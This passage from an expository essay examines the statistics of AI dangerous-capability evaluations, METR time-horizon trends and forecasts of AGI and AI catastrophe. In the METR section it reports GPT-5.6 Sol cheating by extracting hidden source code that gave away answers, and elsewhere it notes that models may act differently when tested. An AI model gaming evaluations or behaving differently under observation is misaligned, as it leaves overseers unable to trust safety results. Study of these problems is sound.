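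They also propose a sequential test, which lets the evaluator check the results as they arrive. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. For example, suppose she stops once the results are 20 times as probable at a rate of 0.1% as at 1%. By the 1/c bound, a model with a rate of 1% will reach that point at most 5% of the time. If every attempt fails, she can stop after 332, about 30% fewer than the 473 in the fixed plan. But no stopping rule with this error rate can clear a model after fewer than 299 straight failures, because a model with a rate of 1% would fail every attempt in a shorter run more than 5% of the time. For the same reason, sequential testing cannot greatly reduce the 30,000 attempts needed for a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

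Bukkapatnam and Karuturi add Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several capabilities at once. Whether an evaluator needs a correction depends on what she will announce. If she will list which of ten capabilities are absent, she faces the same problem as with the 20 checkpoints, and a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 299 clean attempts to 528 for each capability. If she will call the model safe only when it passes all ten tests, she needs no correction. A model with any of the capabilities would be called safe only if it passed the test for that capability, which happens at most 5% of the time.

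These guarantees depend on independent trials with the same chance of success. Suppose the 100 attempts were ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either solves a given task every time or never does. She then has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 3%. If the scores varied, she could estimate this clustering from the data, but when every score is zero, the data look the same whether or not the attempts are independent. She therefore has to justify assuming independence by how she designed the test. Giving the model a hundred different tasks would help.

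Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, uses a Bayes factor to calculate how far a test that finds no harmful answers should shift someone's belief. The calculation compares an elevated rate of harmful answers with an acceptable rate half as large. With 520 prompts, the size of a common benchmark called AdvBench, finding no harmful answers is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Someone who started with even odds on the two rates should then put only 7% on the higher one. If the rates are instead 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

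Kaur also calculates, correctly, that for the two higher rates, observing no failures is stronger evidence than observing one. A rate of 1% would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1. It is easy to misread this comparison as showing that a test with no failures could outweigh a demonstration that the model can produce something catastrophic.

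### When elicitation fails

All these calculations assume that the test gave the model a fair chance to succeed. Evaluators try to bring out a model's best performance through elicitation, which may include trying many prompts, supplying tools, or training the model further on similar tasks. If they do this badly, a capable model may fail every time.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% probability that a model is capable of some dangerous task, and her test would expose a capable model 90% of the time. An incapable model always fails. After a clean result, the probability that the model is capable is

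0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) = 2.4%.

Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the elicitation failed altogether, so that even a capable model had no chance of success. A capable model then produces a clean result with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 0.37, and the posterior probability becomes

0.20 × 0.37 / (0.20 × 0.37 + 0.80) = 8.5%.

More trials would reduce only the 10% chance of missing a capable model when elicitation works. Even with unlimited trials, the posterior probability that the model is capable would not fall below 7.0%, because if elicitation fails, it fails in every trial. If the evaluator instead halved the chance of elicitation failure to 15% and ran no extra trials, the posterior would fall to 5.5%. In this example, she should spend her next month on better prompts and tools.

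Assessing severity leads to the same advice. If the elicitation was certain to work, the claim "the model is not capable" has a severity of 0.90, because the test would have detected a capable model 90% of the time. If the elicitation had a 30% chance of failing, the severity falls to 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.63. An error statistician would accept this figure only if the 30% were a real failure rate. Without such a rate, she would limit the conclusion to what was tested, for example that the success rate with these prompts and tools is below 3%.

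Evaluators could estimate how often the procedure fails by running it on models they know have the ability. If it brought out the ability in ten out of ten such models, the 95% upper limit for its failure rate would still be 26%. Bringing the limit below 10% would take 29 successes out of 29, and the evaluators would also have to argue that the new model resembles those 29.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a case in which better elicitation greatly raised a model's score. In a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the errors when given one attempt at each, and all of them when given several.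 If the first score had come from 100 independent tasks, the upper end of its 95% interval would have been near 11%. That interval would have correctly described the model's performance in the first setup but greatly underestimated what the model could do with better scaffolding.

Better elicitation also improves the evidence from each trial. In an invented example, Kaur considers a red-team campaign, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign is nine times as probable with a safe model as with a dangerous one. A fixed benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would favour safety by a factor of only 1.5, so a high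 success rate against dangerous models is not enough to make a good test. Kaur multiplies these factors over repeated campaigns, which is right only if the campaigns fail independently. If three teams all overlook the same tool, their failures provide an amount of evidence closer to that from one campaign than from three independent ones.

Evaluators often have fewer resources than real users. The FAR.AI report on the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists among the field's shortcomings evaluations that run on a fraction of the computing power of real deployments. Models may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, so a test that finds no dangerous capability can mislead even when its prompts and tools are good.

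Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. That conclusion seems too strong when the concern is misuse by people, because the evaluator then only has to elicit more from the model than attackers would, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge. She may be able to do so if attackers can't get the weights and she can either train the model on the dangerous task or use a version without safety training. Once the weights are public, attackers can do almost everything she can, and they have more time. The argument is more convincing for a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester managed to elicit.

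Another way to deal with weak elicitation is to test something easier than the dangerous task. The blog post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* observes that most existing tests are reassuring when a model fails but hard to interpret when it succeeds. This is compatible with what Barnett and Thiergart say, because they are concerned with a different gap. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide someone through making one, but a model that answers them well may still be of little practical help. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires a large margin of safety before developers rely on a model's inability. It cites GPT-2 as a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but warns that later improvements in scaffolding could still make a system dangerous. The further a model falls short on easy tasks, the more elicitation would have to improve to make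 it dangerous. This argument becomes less useful as models improve, because they pass the easy tests.

### Stating the assumptions

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, constructs a proxy task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from the proxy to the risk. The proxy may be poor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developers can't observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with AI, so they may have to settle for a proxy such as a multiple-choice test on synthesizing a pathogen. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) write in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate as well as understate what a model can do in actual use, partly because they favour tasks that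 can be specified precisely.

In an earlier paper, Barnett and Thiergart argued that developers should state and justify such assumptions whenever an evaluation forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published a template along these lines, which combines the test results with an explanation of why the tests were sufficient, including evidence that the evaluators followed good elicitation practice. The institute considers this adequate for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence should fall as results approach the danger threshold.

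In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their models' evaluation results, which often looked strong, indicated that the models were safe.

Both approaches give developers a reason to report their assumptions. A Bayesian needs them to work out how likely a capable model would be to fail every attempt, and an error statistician needs them to audit the test. For the hacking task, a useful report might read: "The model had no successes in 100 attempts, one at each of 100 tasks. The 95% upper limit on its success rate with these tools and this computing budget is 3%. The same procedure elicited the ability in 9 of 10 models known to have it." A reader who doubts the elicitation can then substitute her own estimate of how often it fails.

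### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* proposes a much more direct test of biological risk, in which novices would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half would have only the internet. Each would get $50,000, perhaps three months, and a laboratory like one someone might set up in a garage.

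Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a more limited trial of this kind, with harmless materials and a fully equipped laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The main outcome was whether each participant completed three tasks that model the central part of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

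Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that AI does not help was 0.76. The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The p-value alone provides very little evidence of absence. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion and 73% power to detect a tripling.

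The interval is more informative, and gives fairly good evidence against a tripling of the completion rate. The claim that AI less than doubled the rate has a severity of about 0.9 by a normal approximation, well above what the 36% power would suggest, because the group with AI did slightly worse. But this rests on nine people. If two more participants with AI had finished, the interval's upper limit would have risen from 2.6 to about 3.5. A Bayesian who considered only no effect and a doubling, and thought them equally likely beforehand, would still give the doubling a probability of about 28%.

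To show that AI does not double the completion rate, Hong and colleagues would have had to use a doubling as the tested hypothesis, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use their threshold. If the completion rate were 6.6% in both groups, they would have needed roughly 360 people in each group to reject a doubling with 80% power, almost five times as many as they had.

The completion rates also discard information, because they count someone who nearly finished the same as someone who never began. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five laboratory tasks in the trial, which included basic pipetting and a measurement of RNA. They estimated that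 AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that AI helps is 85.5%.

The Bayesian estimate does not contradict the ratio of 0.79, because it is for a single typical task, while 0.79 is for completing three of them. It is a coincidence that both intervals end at 2.62. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but five tasks are few to pool. Hong and colleagues got similar pooled estimates from other models, which is reassuring, but they chose the analysis after the main one proved uninformative, so it has no error rate fixed in advance. The result is best read as a reason to expect a modest benefit and to plan the next trial around that benefit. It does not support the claim that AI provides no help, and Hong and colleagues do not make that claim.

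The upper limits also apply only to the people and models in the trial. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models, improved tools or more practised users might do better. Recruiting 360 novices for each group would have narrowed the interval but would not have shown what a trained biologist could achieve with the same models.

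## Extrapolating a trend in AI capabilities

The trial with novices used AI models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Forecasters estimate how capable future models will be by measuring past models and extending the trend. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on software and research tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It found that the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

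### From task results to a trend line

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the method. METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to that model's results:

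p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the model completes 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 71 minutes. These values are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

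METR computes the interval around a horizon with a hierarchical bootstrap. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. The interval is error-statistical because it describes how much the estimate would vary if METR drew different samples of tasks.

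METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR fits each AI model's curve without using its release date, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Extending the line beyond the last AI model assumes that the trend will continue.

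### How uncertain one horizon is

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is so high because few of the tasks are too hard for the model. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

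In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its time horizon estimates depend on choices in the analysis. The choice of tasks matters most. METR has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the resulting intervals often extend by a factor of 2 in each direction. The bootstrap accounts for this source of uncertainty but not for most of the others.

One of the others is the shape of the success curve. Reasonable alternatives change the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The logistic curve fits easy tasks poorly. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, it gives a 99.9% chance of success on one-minute tasks, so even a few careless failures there force the fit towards a lower β. The flatter curve tends to cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its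 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

A handful of tasks can also change the result. METR has published about 15% of the suite, and developers could have trained on those tasks. Leaving them out lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, whereas for most other models it changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all the difference for Opus 4.6 comes from a few public research-engineering tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

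The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimated times are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the most capable AI models. To estimate this effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. Most of these adjustments lower the estimate but keep it inside the original interval. Without them, a reader who sees an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours might assume that errors in either direction are equally likely.

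In June 2026 the scoring rule mattered more than any of this. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depends on how one counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
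|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between the first and last rows equals about 20 months of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. A Bayesian would call this using a prior, and it was a sensible way to assess the risk. But a forecaster cannot then count GPT-5.6 Sol as further evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret the model's result.

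### How fast the horizon grows

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it reported doubling times from three starting dates. The last column below shows how long a 12-hour horizon would become after one more year of growth at each rate, which multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/doubling time in days).

| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours |
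| 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours |

The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which would put the horizon after a year between 58 and 128 hours. Both of the other forecasts fall outside that range. The interval takes the starting date as given, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which date to use, which is larger than the uncertainty it includes. Starting in 2019 gives a forecaster a longer record, while starting in 2024 limits the record to the period most like the present, and the scores are not enough to show which choice is right. The current horizon is also uncertain. At a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon of 5.3 hours would grow to 37 hours in a year, and one of 66 hours would grow to 455.

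Changing the tasks also changed the trend. With the old suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. With the new suite of 228, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper. METR believes that the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time therefore describes progress on a particular set of tasks, and METR had no rigid rule for selecting them.

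Errors that affect every horizon equally do much less harm. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the line would move up without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with allowances for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would have led it to underestimate the lengths of those tasks in particular and so changed the slope.

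The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best AI models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, at 40. Some of the growth in 2024 may therefore reflect the scale. But from o1 to Opus 4.6, beyond the easier range, the horizon still doubled about every 100 days.

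### Four curves through the same data

All of these forecasts assume that growth stays exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests this assumption with a Bayesian item response model. Like NIST's hierarchical model, it estimates the AI models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, and an AI model's ability depends on its release date, with random variation added to each. The author tried four curves for the growth of ability over time.

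The straight line corresponds to exponential growth, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). The quadratic curve accelerates. The power law can either accelerate or slow down, but the data favoured acceleration. The saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the past almost equally well, and their dates for two distant milestones were very different:

| Curve | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
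|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Each date is a posterior mean, with a 95% credible interval in brackets. Under exponential growth, the interval for 125 years begins in June 2031, a year and a half after the mean date under the quadratic curve. The intervals are also too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the model treats the human times as exact.

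The author also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the data contained practically no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that an exponential or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit results going back to 2019 better than the other curves. The author added the older results, and the four curves still fit almost equally well. The longer record has a visible kink at about the time growth sped up, and none of the smooth curves fits it well.

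### The dispute over the 80% horizon

Someone who wants to delegate work to an AI model may care more about an 80% success rate than a 50% one. The same post claimed that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. The argument depends on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an AI model completes a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, an easier one of the same length 97% of the time and a harder one 35% of the time. If the three kinds are equally common, it completes only 71% of them. The hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy ones can raise it, since success can't exceed 100%. The 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task, which the author calls marginal, is therefore shorter than the 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty. At 50%, easier tasks raise the average as much as harder ones lower it, so the two horizons are the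 same.

The author assumed that METR's figure was a typical horizon. METR's researcher replied that it was closer to a marginal one, because METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of a given length, including hard ones. The author accepted the correction but maintained that the figure matched neither definition exactly. For the newest AI model then in the data, the typical 80% horizon was about 110 minutes, METR's figure was 42 minutes, and the marginal horizon was about 5 minutes.

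A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition, and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that the post's model had treated errors in the human times as differences in difficulty. Many of the longer tasks have only an estimated time, and if a "four-hour" task really takes one hour, it will look unusually easy for its length. His own model used only tasks with measured times. His explanation is plausible, and it greatly weakens the original criticism of METR. But two Bayesian models with the same definition of the horizon still disagreed by a factor of more than ten, so for now an 80% horizon depends heavily on the statistical model used to estimate it.

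Replacing the typical horizon with the marginal one has a smaller effect on the forecasts. It delays the date at which the 80% horizon reaches 125 years by about 20 months under exponential growth, and by 10 to 12 months under the two accelerating curves. The choice of curve affects the forecasts more than the choice of horizon does.

### Averaging over the curves or testing them

A Bayesian can keep all the curves and take a weighted average of their forecasts. If the posteriors in the table are roughly lognormal, the probability that the 50% horizon reaches 125 years before 2031 is close to zero under exponential growth, about 0.85 under the quadratic curve and about 0.7 under the power law. Weighting these three curves equally gives a combined probability of 0.52. Putting 80% of the weight on exponential growth and 10% on each of the others gives 0.16. Adding the saturating curve and weighting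 all four equally gives 0.39.

Bayes' theorem will hardly change her weights, because the curves fit the past data almost equally well. Her answer is still a coherent summary of what she believes, and anyone who has to set a budget for 2030 needs a number like it. But most of it comes from her prior, so she should publish her weights and the forecast under each curve. Readers who would weight the curves differently can then recalculate the answer.

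An error statistician would report that none of the four curves has passed a severe test, because the same data would probably have fitted just as well if that curve were false. She can still endorse the weaker, well-tested claim that the horizon on tasks like METR's grew fast from 2023 to early 2026. Even if GPT-4's horizon was at the top of its interval (6.9 minutes) and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom (5.3 hours), the horizon grew 46-fold in 35 months, doubling every 6.3 months or faster. The claim that this growth will continue to 2030 is not well tested.

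To learn more, she would test predictions on results not used in the fit. METR did this for its success curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted the missing results best, so giving each model its own slope probably adds more noise than information. The LessWrong post compared its growth curves in a similar way, by scoring how well each curve predicts each result from all the others. Neither check tests forecasting well, because the curves are fitted to data from the same period as the results they predict. A stricter test would fit each curve to the AI models released before some date and predict the results of later ones.

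The result for Opus 4.6 shows how weak such a test can be over a short period. METR had estimated the time horizon of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. Doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days would put the horizon two and a half months later at 7.0, 7.9 and 9.6 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains all three, so the result ruled out none of the doubling times. If the error is a factor of 2 in each direction, the intervals around the predictions from doubling times of 89 and 196 days would take about 11 months to stop overlapping. Adding longer tasks with measured human times would help more than measuring more AI models, because the models all attempt the same tasks and share the errors in those tasks.

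### Evidence from late 2026

METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AI models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

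Another METR investigation, at Anthropic, found signs of a change in the trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Since the interval excludes 1, it is evidence against a constant rate. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how METR chose October 2025. If METR searched the scores for the month with the sharpest bend, the interval would need a correction, as in the comparison of 20 checkpoints.

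The forecast also depends on which AI models are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A single jump and a steeper slope lead to very different forecasts, because a jump raises all future scores by a fixed amount, while a steeper slope raises them by a growing amount.

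A trend on test tasks may also fail to predict performance on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolated horizons exaggerate what AI models can do in real research by a large and growing margin.

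Naam is right that OpenAI's data imply shorter horizons than METR's. A logistic curve through the midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, compared with METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. These figures imply a doubling about every five months, which is less damaging to METR's estimate of the growth rate. The calculation is rough because it uses only two ranges, and both horizons lie at or near the edge of the data. Naam's claim that the gap is widening concerns the 80% horizon between June and October, when OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations.

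### The timelines model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its supporting models extrapolates METR's 80% horizon to the point at which the forecasters expect a "superhuman coder", which ranges from 1.5 months to 10 years depending on the forecaster. They gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings on this curve take

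4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

The total stays below 45 months for every n, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. Both curves in the table start at the model's initial value of 15 minutes.

| Months after the start | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

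After a year the curves differ by a factor of only 1.2, far less than the error in a single horizon estimate. By the time measurements could distinguish them, the accelerating curve would be close to the forecasters' thresholds.

A computational physicist who examined the code objected in a long published critique that the forecasters had given little reason for the 10% and no uncertainty estimate for it. With 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and with 15%, after 30. The starting horizon doesn't affect that date, so the curve would reach infinity just as soon from 15 nanoseconds as from 15 minutes. The physicist also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

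The critic also objected to what the model implied about the past. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research and applies this assumption to every curve, so even the "exponential" one accelerates. When the critic ran this part backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had himself estimated that AI tools made progress only 3 to 30% faster. The model therefore failed the kind of held-out test an error statistician would ask for, and this test could be run without waiting until 2027.

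Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared and accepted several of its points. He agreed that a widely shared graph of the trend did not represent the model's output, and he promised to withdraw one argument for acceleration. A later version of the model included uncertainty about the 10%. Lifland still disagreed with the critic about method. The forecasters also said they preferred a second model, in which the horizon curve matters less. The critic replied that this model uses the same curve for part of its calculation.

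The case for some acceleration is reasonable. In a post for METR, one of the main researchers behind the time horizon finds it plausible that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite horizon, which would require growth to eventually become faster than exponential. He adds that there is little data on how much faster. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the parameter that controls this can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Giving weights to two curves was a legitimate Bayesian choice, but fixing the 10% treated the most important number as certain, so no later measurement could have corrected it through Bayes' theorem.

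## Giving a probability to an event without precedent

A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend can start from several years of measurements. Some of the most important questions about AI have no comparable data. AI has never matched human experts at most of their work or caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can count how often either event happens, but experts still publish probabilities for both.

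### Current answers

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it by 2047.

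The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, and their median probability for that is 0.8. By the product rule, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different experts.

A forecast can depend more on how the event is defined than on who makes the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mention a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. The question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%, whereas the FRI experts' answers imply about 20% for AGI by 2039.

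In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panelists about AI catastrophe. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines an AI catastrophe as an event in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to die by its end. Panelists answered for two scenarios, one of slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress by 2030, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' figures without assuming either scenario.

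| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | not given |

We would expect the last row from someone who gave rapid progress a probability of about one in four and treated every other case as slow.

FRI now also publishes forecasts by a group of AI models. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that their probability of AI killing about a billion people is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust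 on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers about extinction or extreme disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

Part of this spread comes from wording. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" for extinction and others include the collapse of civilization. But wording can't explain Hubinger's figure. Extinction is a special case of FRI's catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than the catastrophe. Yet Hubinger's probability of extinction within ten years is at least five times the median expert's probability of the catastrophe by 2050.

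### The case against these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They see only three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic.

A forecaster could point to past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

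She could instead rely on a theory. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts larger than any they have observed, because they have recorded thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with energy. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. An AI catastrophe depends on technology and politics, for which nobody has a comparably reliable model.

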